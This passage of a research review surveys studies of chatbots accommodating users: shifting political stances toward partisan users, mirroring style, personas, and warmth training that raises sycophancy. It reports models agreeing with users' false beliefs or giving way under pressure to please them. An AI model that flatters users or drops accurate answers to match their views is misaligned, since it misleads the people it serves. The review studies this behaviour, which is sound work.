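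A system's behaviour on one contested topic doesn't predict its behaviour on another. DeepSeek refused only about a third of the questions about Catalan independence, and its stance shifted with the user more than any other system's did. Grok leaned toward keeping Catalonia in Spain regardless of who was asking.

### Why refusals count

Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal when the system gives no view of its own, even if it sets out both sides at length. "I think both sides have real merit" counts as a position because the system presents the balance as its own judgement. The definition is broad, and many users would call a fair summary of the arguments a good answer, but a system that gives only a summary to some users and its own view to others is adjusting to them.

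Scoring refusals at the midpoint hides differences in how models respond. A system that refuses everyone, one that recommends a compromise to everyone, and one that gives liberals a 10 and conservatives a 0 would all average 5. Averaging separately for each user would reveal the third system's pattern but would not distinguish the first two. In the real data, DeepSeek's stance on abortion rises by 1.53 points for each step toward the liberal end of the five users when refusals are excluded, but by only 0.36 when they count as 5.

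Leaving refusals out creates the opposite problem, because the remaining answers may not be typical. DeepSeek's slope of 1.53 rests on 178 answers out of 700, and the other 522 are unknown. Timoneda calculated the lowest and highest possible slopes by filling in the missing answers with whatever would lower or raise the slope most. GPT's slope, 0.79 with refusals excluded, stayed between 0.32 and 1.08, so GPT accommodated users on abortion whatever the missing answers would have been. DeepSeek's could range from −2.04 to 2.76. A less severe test, which assumes that a system's likelihood of answering changes in only one direction between liberals and conservatives, also supports accommodation by DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok, but not by Claude.

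The earlier parts of the conversation also matter, because the systems replied to four statements of the user's views before the user asked the direct question. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda had two language models score those replies on the same abortion scale. By the last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 with strong conservatives and 6.9 with strong liberals. DeepSeek then refused to answer many of those users when they asked what it thought, but it had already agreed with them a good deal. Grok, unusually, argued against strong liberals, and its replies to them averaged 3.5.

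A change in refusals can also hide a change in how versions of a model respond to users. Timoneda ran the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 five months later. With refusals scored at 5, their averages differed only slightly, at 5.10 and 4.72. But Grok 3 followed users in both directions, giving strong liberals an average of 9.2 once it took a position under pressure. Grok 4.3 still followed conservatives but gave strong liberals between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often they had pressed it.

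### Pizza, climate and Nazism

Every system's answers about pineapple shifted toward the user's opinion to some degree. The shift was smallest for Mistral, at 1.7 points for each of the two steps from pineapple hater to pineapple lover, and largest for Grok, at 4.3. Claude averaged 4.5 with haters and 8.2 with lovers. Gemma's answers, which did not shift on abortion, moved 3.8 points per step.

Timoneda concludes that models show restraint on politics because of a policy, not because they lack the ability to tailor their answers. The conversations about pizza show that the models have this ability, but not that anyone at Google or Anthropic decided how a model should treat a conservative who asks about abortion. The models might instead have learned in training to avoid controversy in general. Timoneda acknowledges that the study measures what deployed systems do, not what their developers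 intended.

On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral hardly changed their answers. Even with strong sceptics, each averaged at least 9.8 on a scale where 10 means that warming is mainly human-caused and a serious threat. Grok averaged 9.6 when the conversation opened with the question, but 6.8 with strong sceptics. It also fell to 8.4 with users who strongly accepted the science, so accommodation can't explain all of the drop with sceptics. Gemma adjusted by refusing more often to take a position with sceptics. It took one in only 52 to 58 percent of its answers to them, compared with at least 96 percent of its answers to others.

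All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. Initial scores wrongly suggested that Grok and Gemma softened under pressure, because the judges saw the replies without the questions. When asked whether Nazism "was evil or not", both models had replied "Yes", which the judges often scored as neutral or even as a defence of Nazism. Reading the one-word answers in context removed the effect.

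### Carrying a guess to a new subject

In the abortion conversations, users had said what they thought about abortion, so a model's answers could reflect a guess about the person or a response to the stated opinion. To separate the two, Timoneda had the same users ask whether people should have free access to guns, a topic they hadn't mentioned. A model that had inferred the user was conservative might lean toward gun rights.

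On guns, only Grok's answers moved toward the politics the user had shown on abortion, by 0.27 points per step, or about one point between the strongest conservative and the strongest liberal. The evidence is thin because the two judges' scores correlated at only 0.40 on guns, compared with 0.92 on abortion, and the effect was no longer significant with Claude as the only judge. The order of the questions may also have contributed to the shift. Users asked to be placed on the political scale just before they asked about guns, and Grok gave a number in 248 of 250 conversations, so its guess was already in the conversation when it answered. However, DeepSeek also gave a guess in two-thirds of its conversations, and its answers on guns showed no clear link to the user's politics.

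This result is much weaker than what Fu and colleagues found with explicit identities, which moved all 13 of their models on issues the user had not mentioned. The studies used different models and questions, but models seem to make more use of a political identity they are given than of one they have inferred themselves.

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) report broader effects of political views that users never state outright. They had a DeepSeek model play users with one of five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and one of three tones (confrontational, curious or sympathetic). The simulated users argued with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots converged toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, and most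 strongly with extreme users.

The 60 to 90 percent figure calls for caution. The simulated user had instructions to persuade the chatbot, and to end the chat with one codeword if it judged that it had succeeded and another if it gave up. A friendly acknowledgement might have been enough for it to use the success codeword. Many of the users' positions were also easy to accept. A chatbot could, without contradicting itself, agree with both the right-wing populist, who believes that people have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal, who believes that medical professionals should determine whether vaccines are safe.

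The questions at the end of the conversations are more informative because every user asked them in the same words. One question was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT flatly denied this in over 85 percent of conversations with centrist and liberal users, but in only about 60 to 70 percent with extreme conservatives. The softer replies were not false, but they typically acknowledged "concerns" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no to almost everyone. Its account of the main cause of global warming, which none of the set discussions had covered, also didn't vary with the user's politics.

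Restaurant suggestions are some of the best evidence that the chatbots had formed an impression of the person. ChatGPT gave 39 percent of its suggestions of health-food and vegan places to the extreme liberal, when an even split among the five outlooks would have given each 20 percent. Grok gave 25 to 27 percent of its suggestions of ethnic restaurants to the mainstream liberal, the same to the centrist, and 14 percent to each of the two conservatives. Suggestions of bars and Italian or traditional American restaurants were spread fairly evenly. A request for somewhere to eat contains no political claim to agree with, so the chatbots seem to have applied a stereotype about the user. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the chatbots learned such associations from their training text.

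Models probably tailor their answers less to real users. Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as a likely upper bound, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. They therefore also analyzed 7,674 political conversations in WildChat, excluding requests for a particular political perspective. They scored wording using 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", on a scale from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). Each one-point increase in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point increase in ChatGPT's.

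The figure rose to 0.42 in comparisons of different conversations with the same user. This suggests that the words in the current conversation affect ChatGPT's replies more than any lasting picture of the user does. For example, the replies may change when a person writes "illegal immigrant" one day and "undocumented worker" the next. ChatGPT could do this by reusing the user's phrases, much as Pickering and Garrod's priming account would predict for people, without guessing anyone's politics.

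### The same person, introduced in different ways

Findings about how models treat a group can depend heavily on how the experiment reveals that the user belongs to it. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested this by conveying the same age, gender or race through names, explicit statements and previous conversations. Names and explicit statements appeared in either the system prompt or the user's message, and the conversations came from either real people or language models. Seven models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, answered 1,666 questions on subjects such as medical symptoms, salaries, personal disputes and politics.

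The kind of cue about the user can change the gaps between groups even when answers correlate highly. For example, the models told older users to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often than younger ones, but only when the prompt stated their age. Answers under any two kinds of cue still correlated at between 0.91 and 0.96, mostly because the questions themselves call for different answers. A model that says "see a doctor" for chest pain but not for a paper cut will do so however the user is introduced.

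Weeber and colleagues tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and characteristic. Stating the characteristic explicitly in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of them, real conversation histories in 9, and a name in the system prompt in 1. A model may reasonably take "I am 62" as a hint that age is relevant, since people usually mention their age for a reason. It may not connect a name or a writing style to the same characteristic.

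The histories usually had different effects from the explicit statements, not just weaker ones. Real histories produced significant differences in 9 combinations, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only 2 of those, a different cue each time. So researchers can't estimate how a chatbot treats its older users in practice by telling it a user's age and scaling down the result.

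Political questions showed some of the fewest differences between groups. This fits Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' finding that models respond far more to a user's stated ideology than to race, gender or age. Weeber and colleagues did not vary the user's politics, so their results don't show how much the explicit label in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment exaggerates what a conservative would see in everyday use. But they do give a reason to expect some exaggeration, because "As a conservative Republican" is about as explicit as a cue can be and comes directly before the question in the user's message, where explicit statements had the most effect.

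## What persona and style-matching instructions change

A chatbot's replies depend on its deployer's instructions as well as on who is asking. Three kinds of instruction are easy to confuse because each can make a model sound more like its user.

| Instruction | Invented example | What changes if the model follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold these views | "You are a conservative radio host." | Its stance, for every user |
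| Talk like a person | "Write the way people chat." | Its register, for every user |
| Match this user | "Mirror the user's tone and wording." | Its register, differently for each user |

Of the persona and style instructions, only "match this user" requires convergence. A model playing a conservative radio host will agree with conservative users, but it will give progressive users the same opinions. A chatty model will resemble chatty users without having adapted to them. A persona strengthens convergence only if it makes the model's replies vary more from user to user, with each reply shifted toward the user it addresses.

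### "I am" and "You are"

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *GermanPartiesQA*, compared telling a model who the user is with telling it whom to play. Their prompts described leading German politicians either as the user ("I am Friedrich Merz") or as the model's role ("You are Friedrich Merz"), and added the politician's party, gender, year of birth and education. Six commercial models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, then answered "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official online quiz that shows German voters which parties they agree with.

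A model scores 1 on a statement if it gives the party's official answer, 0 if it gives the opposite answer, and 0.5 if either the model or the party is neutral but not both. The researchers expected the "I am" prompt to move a model part of the way toward the politician's party and the "You are" prompt to move it all the way.

The table shows ChatGPT-3.5's percentage agreement with each politician's own party, as reported in an earlier version of *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024).

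| Politician's party | No persona | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 61.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| Christian Democrats | 54.7 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
| Greens | 63.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| Free Democrats | 53.3 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) | 43.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| The Left | 58.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 |

On average, agreement rose by 8.9 points when the user claimed to be a politician ("I am") and by 8.6 when the model was told to be one ("You are"). The two wordings differed more for individual politicians. The model moved 4.4 points further when told to be Merz, a Christian Democrat, than when the user claimed to be him. For the Left's leader, it moved 3.8 points further when the user made the claim. Repeated runs usually varied by only about a point, so these differences are probably real, but they don't consistently favour either wording.

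Giving ChatGPT-3.5 the role of the AfD's Alice Weidel clearly did not change its politics completely. In that role, its agreement was 55.9 percent with her party and 63.8 percent with Merz's Christian Democrats. Some of the AfD's rise from 43.3 percent could come from refusals, because the researchers recorded them as neutral, and a model that always answers "neutral" scores at least 50 percent with every party. Refusals can't explain the whole shift, since neutral answers would have lowered agreement with the Christian Democrats, which rose by nine points.

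Inaccurate information about the parties may explain part of the shortfall. The 2025 study found that models were often wrong about what the parties had said, especially centrist parties. Even a chatbot that users had built to play Weidel, the most popular of 22 such bots on the companion site Character.ai, agreed with her party only 58 percent of the time. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers also shifted less than those of ChatGPT-4o or Cohere's Command R+ when the models were given a politician's role.

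Batzner and colleagues conclude that models shift toward whatever persona the prompt contains. They call this persona-based steerability and think "sycophancy" is the wrong word for it. Their term is useful because it doesn't imply a reason for the shift. The similar scores for "I am" and "You are" could have two explanations. ChatGPT-3.5 may have treated "I am Friedrich Merz" as a request to answer as Merz, much as models may have misread "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. Or it may have understood that Merz was the user and tailored its answers to him.

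### Giving a model its own politics

One way to distinguish between these explanations is to give the model one identity and the user another. If a description of the user affects the output only because the model treats it as its own role, assigning the model a different role should remove most of that effect.

Fu and colleagues gave political personas to five of their 13 models: o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2. The system prompt told the model it belonged to the Outsider Left, the centrist Stressed Sideliners or the Faith and Flag Conservatives. The user had one of the same three identities, a stated opinion, both or neither.

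The model's persona explained between 11.2 and 24.9 percent of the variance in its stance. It explained more than the user's identity did for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, and the two were nearly equal for Mistral. For o4-mini, the user's identity explained more, at 14.5 percent compared with 11.2 percent for the persona. Most of the remaining variance came from differences between the news items. This is unsurprising because a model may take different sides on a minimum wage and a pollution rule whatever its persona.

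Whether the model had a persona explained at most 1.3 percent of the variance in how far the user moved it. In an invented example, a conservative user moves the model four points to the right on the left-right scale with or without a persona, from −2 to +2 with no persona, from −5 to −1 with a left-wing one, and from +2 to +6 with a right-wing one.

This counts against the idea that models simply mistake the user's identity for their own, since the user's identity still had an effect when the model already had one. Models may still have made that mistake with Batzner and colleagues' prompts, because "I am Friedrich Merz" followed by a questionnaire is easier to misread than Fu and colleagues' description, which appears under a heading that marks it as information about the user.

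The effects of the persona and the user seem to have been additive, at least in single replies with these three personas. The unchanged average doesn't establish this, because a conservative persona could move six points for conservatives and two for progressives and still average four. But the effect of the user's identity would then depend on the model's persona, and no such interaction explained more than 4.2 percent of the variance in stance.

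So a company that worries about its chatbot siding with partisan users probably can't fix this by giving it a moderate persona. Its answers would move closer to the centre on average, but the gap between its answers to conservatives and its answers to progressives would stay about the same.

Personas with no political content can also change a model's politics. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach and a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. Most results stayed in the test's left-libertarian quarter, but the full set covered 14 to 35 percent of the compass for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 37 to 49 percent for models with at least 70 billion.

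The researchers then added an explicit political label to every persona. The label "right-authoritarian" moved all seven models in the intended direction. It moved Llama 3.1 70B by 4.7 points on the economic axis and 7.2 on the social axis, on scales from −10 to 10. The label "left-libertarian" moved that model only 1.0 and 1.9 points in the opposite direction, where it had less room to move.

When given the left-libertarian label, three of the four smaller models moved to the right on economics, including Qwen2.5-7B, which moved 2.8 points. A lack of room to move left can't explain this. The models may have associated "libertarian" with free markets, which is how Americans usually use the word.

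Paraphrasing the instructions also moved Mistral 7B's average position on the social axis by 1.5 points, compared with 1.25 for the left-libertarian label. Bernardelle and colleagues' personas had no user to respond to, so their study doesn't measure convergence. It suggests that a deployer who assigns a model political views should check which views it expresses.

### Telling a model to match the user

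Telling a model to match a user's style has produced small gains in function-word similarity. Durandard and colleagues tested three methods on one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used 300 texts: 100 opening messages from real users in WildChat, 100 from UltraChat (conversations between two copies of ChatGPT) and 100 excerpts from novels.

The first method gave the model an empathetic persona. The second explained language style matching (LSM) and told the model to use each kind of function word as often as the prompt did. The third changed the model's word choices directly. Before each new word, a program compared the reply so far with the user's text. If the reply had too few articles, for example, the program made articles more likely to come next.

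The table gives average LSM as a percentage. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over the model without help (p < 0.01).

| Method | WildChat | UltraChat | Novels | Average | Average relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 57.4 | 79.1 | 64.4 | |
| Empathetic persona | 59.8 | 60.3 | 79.6 | 66.7 | 6.2%* |
| Told to maximise LSM | 60.0* | 62.5* | 79.1 | 67.2* | 7.3%* |
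| Altered word probabilities | 61.1* | 66.7* | 85.3* | 71.1* | 13.2%* |

The evidence that the persona has an effect is weak. None of its scores differs significantly from the baseline; only its average relative increase does. That increase is also larger than the 3.6 percent rise in the average score, from 64.4 to 66.7, because the researchers calculated a percentage change for each reply and then averaged the changes. If one reply rises from 40 to 60 and another falls from 60 to 40, the changes of +50 and −33 percent average about +8 percent, even though the average score stays at 50.

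The persona prompt also asked for several things at once. It told the model to be supportive and humble, with a hint of low self-esteem, but also to mirror the user's language and seek agreement. Any gain could therefore come from the request to mirror the user and have little to do with empathy. (Agreeable personas have a clearer effect on whether models endorse what users believe.)

The user's text was fixed, so any increase in LSM must come from the model. But the persona may have raised the score by making the model's prose more conversational for everyone. Durandard and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-2, to measure how predictable the replies were. The persona's replies to WildChat users were much more predictable than the baseline's, which could mean that the persona relied on stock phrases. Scoring each reply against a different user's message would have shown how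 much of the gain was specific to the user.

Explicit instructions to match the user worked on chat messages but had no effect on the novels. The model already scored 79.1 on the novels, perhaps because continuing a story calls for similar prose. Even directly changing its word choices left its average score at 71.1, well below the usual range for human conversation.

Style matching seems easier when the style has conspicuous features. In Kou and colleagues' test, for example, OLMo-2-7B could write African American English on request. A model can imitate a dropped verb ending from examples in its training data, but to make articles ("a", "an" and "the") 6 percent of a reply's words, it has to keep count while writing.

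In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tried to raise and lower language coordination through instructions. They had copies of a model play people of unequal rank, such as a school principal and a teacher, and told the copies to aim for a high degree of coordination, a low degree or none.

Their measure differs from the coordination score used on ChatGPT logs. They first had principals talk to principals and teachers to teachers, to find each role's usual rate for eight categories of function word. Suppose pronouns make up 1 percent of a principal's words and 4 percent of a teacher's. When the two talk to each other, the principal coordinates on pronouns if their rate is closer to 4 percent than to 1, and the teacher does if their rate is closer to 1 percent than to 4. A speaker's score is the number of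 categories, out of eight, on which they coordinate. Each cell below gives the lower-ranking speaker's score, then the higher-ranking speaker's.

| Model | No instruction | High | Low | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1, 6.7 | 6.7, 5.3 | 6.6, 5.4 | 6.3, 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1, 7.0 | 7.1, 7.1 | 6.6, 6.7 | 7.0, 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0, 3.9 | 4.5, 5.1 | 3.6, 3.5 | 5.2, 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4.2, 4.0 | 4.4, 3.8 | 4.0, 4.0 | 4.8, 4.9 |

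Telling models how much to coordinate did not work as intended. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower when asked for a high degree of coordination than when not asked, and GPT-5 scored highest when told not to coordinate. Vijjini and colleagues conclude that models understand coordination but lack fine control over it.

The instruction may have been impossible to follow, because the instruction defined coordination by comparing a speaker's average word use across conversations with people of different ranks, and a model in one conversation has no access to the others.

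The measure has a more serious problem, because it doesn't reward two speakers for becoming alike. Suppose that the principal and the teacher both end up using pronouns at a rate of 3 percent. The principal counts as coordinating, since 3 is closer to 4 than to 1, but the teacher doesn't. Whenever two speakers use a category at the same rate, only one of them can score on it. Two speakers who matched perfectly in all eight categories would therefore average 4 points each, which is almost exactly what GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored. (Speakers whose rates varied at random would also average about 4.)

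The higher scores are stranger because they require the speakers to swap places. For both to coordinate on pronouns, the principal must use them at a rate above 2.5 percent and the teacher at a rate below it. Llama's uninstructed scores of 7.1 and 6.7 mean that this kind of swap happened in at least 5.8 of the eight categories on average. Each agent may have picked up the style of the role it was talking to, but they did not settle on a style in between. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether an instruction can increase ordinary convergence.

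In separate runs, Vijjini and colleagues also told models how much to let a speaker's rank influence them. Without such an instruction, GPT-5 changed its position in 18.2 percent of conversations with higher-ranking speakers and 15.7 percent with lower-ranking ones. When told to show no bias toward authority, it did so in only 1.8 and 1.6 percent. Llama 3.1 8B changed much less, from 26.6 and 20.5 percent to 20.7 and 15.8. A short instruction meant to reduce the influence of rank can thus make a model much less likely to give way to anyone in an argument.

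In an older experiment, *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) found that personas don't prevent convergence. They gave two groups of GPT-3.5 agents different personality profiles and had them write before and after interacting. The two groups' language was more similar after the interaction. How well an agent kept to its assigned personality depended more on the personality than on whether it had interacted. As with Kandra and colleagues' GPT-4o agents, some of the similarity could come from the agents drifting back to the model's default style.

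### Telling a model to talk like a person

Telling a model to chat like a person could make it look more accommodating just by changing its usual style. Suppose, using invented figures, that pronouns normally make up 6 percent of a chatbot's words, but 12 percent when it has been given this instruction. One user writes casually, with 14 percent pronouns, and another writes formally, with 5 percent. The LSM scores for pronouns can be calculated from these figures.

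| User | Normal chatbot | Told to chat like a person |
|---|---|---|
| Casual (14% pronouns) | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Formal (5% pronouns) | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The chatbot has not adapted to either user. But if most users in a sample were casual, average LSM would rise, and a researcher could easily report that humanlike instructions increase style matching. Calculating a coordination score separately under each instruction would be a better test.

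For stance, the closest study to a test of humanlike instructions is *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025). It compared a prompt that addressed the model as "you" and encouraged independent thinking with one that had the model reason in the third person as someone called Andrew. The idea came from research on how people can gain some distance from a problem by talking to themselves by name.

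In the debate test, the model had to defend an assigned position on one of 100 topics in areas such as energy, health and education. The user disagreed four times, using the same message each time and giving no reason. In another test, the user asked a question that contained a false assumption and then kept defending that assumption. The table shows the average number of turns, out of five, that models lasted before giving way.

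| Model | Debate, "you" | Debate, Andrew | False assumption, "you" | False assumption, Andrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.10 | 4.02 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.81 | 4.56 | 1.59 | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.27 | 4.40 | 3.28 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 4.90 | 4.83 | 3.25 | 3.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.59 | 4.74 | 3.08 | 3.43 |

With the Andrew persona, the models that had given way soonest in debates held their positions much longer. Hong and colleagues report an improvement of up to 63.8 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B's score more than tripled, an increase of over 200 percent. GPT-4o's score could barely improve because it was already close to the maximum.

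Nine of the 11 models did slightly worse at correcting users' false assumptions when they answered as Andrew. A persona probably helps a model stick to its assigned side in a debate because doing so partly means staying in character. But correcting a mistaken user requires noticing the mistake, and a new name doesn't give the model any more knowledge.

Telling models directly not to be sycophantic also had mixed effects. When users defended a stereotype, GPT-4o lasted 2.97 turns before giving way with this instruction, compared with 1.78 with the Andrew persona and 1.49 with the "you" prompt. But in debates, the same instruction made Llama 3.1 8B give way sooner, after 1.76 turns instead of 2.81.

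Andrew is an imperfect stand-in for an instruction to be humanlike because the prompt was designed to encourage detachment. A system prompt that asks for natural, friendly conversation might have the opposite effect. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. Sun, Jun and colleagues compared a model's internal activity under instructions such as "Respond to what the user says" with its activity under instructions such as "Continue the following text". They used the difference to extract a pattern associated with speaking to someone, which they could then strengthen or replace with its opposite.

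When Sun and colleagues strengthened the conversational pattern in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, the model gave way sooner in Hong and colleagues' debates, after 2.39 turns instead of 3.18. When they added the opposite pattern, it lasted 3.76 turns. Llama 3.1 8B responded similarly. This suggests that a stronger orientation toward a listener can increase sycophancy, but they changed the model's internal activity and did not test a prompt. An instruction to talk like a person might activate the pattern only weakly, or might also bring in human habits that work against it, such as stubbornness.

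None of these experiments tested a plain instruction to talk like a person, or a Turing-test prompt, which tells a model to convince a judge that it is human. Hong and colleagues cite OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 as a real case of excessive flattery and agreement, but that case can't show what such an instruction changes, because it wasn't a controlled comparison of the same model with and without one.

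The experiments also measured either register or political stance, never both in the same replies, so it is unclear whether an instruction that makes a model match a user's casual style also makes it more likely to adopt the user's politics. Testing this would require both formal and casual users among conservatives and among progressives. Each would ask the same question with and without the humanlike instruction. If the instruction affected only register, casual users would get more casual replies than formal users, but the instruction would not change the gap between the stances given to conservatives and progressives.

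## Warm personalities, stored profiles and agreement

Developers who want a chatbot to seem human often make it friendly. Friendliness can conflict with honesty because people soften bad news and tell white lies to spare someone's feelings, and a model trained on human text might learn to do the same. Many chatbots also keep notes on their users, which can reveal what each user would like to hear. In most experiments, friendliness or stored information increased agreement with users in at least some models. But these experiments mostly used factual questions and personal dilemmas, so they provide less evidence about political stance.

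### Training a model to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to make models friendlier without changing the content of their answers. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, keeping their meaning and facts the same. They then trained Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. People rated the new versions as warmer than the originals.

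Both versions of each model answered questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The researchers sometimes added a remark about the user's feelings or situation, a wrong answer the user believed, or both. For example, when a user who felt down said the Earth was flat, the original model corrected the mistake, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
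|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Most of the extra errors had little to do with agreeing with the user. In the analysis of false beliefs, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher than the originals' even when the user expressed no belief or emotion. This figure differs from the 7.4 in the table because it comes from a separate regression. So only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to follow the user. The other 7 reflect a general loss of accuracy, which isn't convergence because it doesn't depend on what the user believes.

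The extra training could have lowered accuracy generally by damaging the models, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length still left an accuracy gap of 7.0 points.

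The most important check was to train Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, unemotional "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. If training on these conversations were harmful regardless of tone, the cold models should have got worse too.

Telling the same three models to be warm in a system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect than training them to be warm. When false beliefs were present, performance fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B. The system-prompt experiment is closer to what a company does when it writes persona instructions, but it gives weaker evidence than the training experiment.

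### Whether warmth was to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the damage comes from training on chat logs, whatever their tone. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained two copies of each of three small models, one on ChatGPT's original replies and the other on warm rewrites. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers before training, after training on the original replies, and after training on the warm rewrites.

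| Model | Trivia | Misconceptions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66, 64, 60 | 74, 65, 65 | 59, 57, 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54, 49, 45 | 82, 73, 76 | 66, 63, 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49, 35, 44 | 73, 70, 71 | 68, 58, 59 |

Averaged over these nine results, accuracy fell from 65.7 percent to 59.3 percent with the original replies and 59.8 percent with the warm ones, so warmth made almost no difference overall.

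Both studies could be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues' models all have around 8 billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not run the cold check on their own 8B model, which was also the one that lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, while Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer in their own words. A model that can pick the right option might still soften or abandon that answer when writing to someone who is upset.

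Shi and colleagues' training experiment provides little evidence about whether warmth increases sycophancy, because the models had almost no room to become more sycophantic. They already agreed with the user on 94 to 96 percent of the questions in the sycophancy test before any extra training.

In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues trained Llama to be firm on questions that invite sycophancy and warm when giving emotional support. Its rate of siding with the user fell from 96.3 to 90.4 percent. Training it to answer all the same questions warmly left the rate unchanged. So a model can learn to be warm in one situation and firm in another, although 90 percent is still very high.

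### Agreeable characters

A deployer can also make a chatbot friendly by giving it a friendly character to play. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, wrote 275 characters, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, for 13 small open-weight models. Each model scored each character's agreeableness by rating how well 40 statements from a personality questionnaire described the character. The model then played the character and responded to 4,950 user opinions on subjects such as ethics and politics, which ended with questions like "Don't you agree?"

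A program searched the replies for keywords and scored agreement as 1, partial agreement as 0.5 and disagreement as 0. In the table, the correlation measures how closely a character's agreement with users followed its agreeableness. Cohen's d is the gap in agreement between the more and less agreeable halves of the characters, measured in standard deviations. The last two columns give average agreement scores, multiplied by 100.

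| Model | Correlation | Cohen's d | No character | Playing characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 1.12 | 36 | 5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 1.28 | 12 | 6 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.80 | 1.09 | 17 | 4 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.68 | 0.68 | 36 | 14 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.64 | 0.88 | 32 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.66 | 46 | 29 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 0.46 | 41 | 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.56 | 40 | 32 |
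| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.49 | 48 | 41 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | −0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | −0.33 | 37 | 59 |
| Yi 6B | −0.29 | 0.02 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | −0.60 | 39 | 40 |

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users significantly more. The paper's abstract gives a Cohen's d as high as 2.33, but the largest in its results is 1.28. The change in agreement can be modest even when the correlation is high. By the study's figures, a rise of one standard deviation in agreeableness goes with about 7 more points of agreement in Llama and 4 in OLMo.

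All nine of these models agreed with users less, on average, when playing a character than when answering as an ordinary assistant. For Llama, 99 percent of characters scored at least 5 points below the ordinary assistant, so the disagreeable characters can't explain the drop. Agreeable characters made Llama more compliant than quarrelsome ones did, but less compliant than it was with no character.

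Shah and colleagues suggest that a detailed character helps a model keep its position when a user presses it to agree. The scoring might also contribute to the result, since a keyword-matching program could miss agreement phrased in a character's own idiom. The program also counts any agreement as sycophancy, including agreement with a reasonable opinion.

### Friendliness by instruction

The most direct evidence on friendly instructions and political agreement comes from Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three system prompts, or none. The first instructed the model to put accuracy before agreement, the second to be supportive and voice disagreement very gently, and the third to agree even if that made its answers less accurate.

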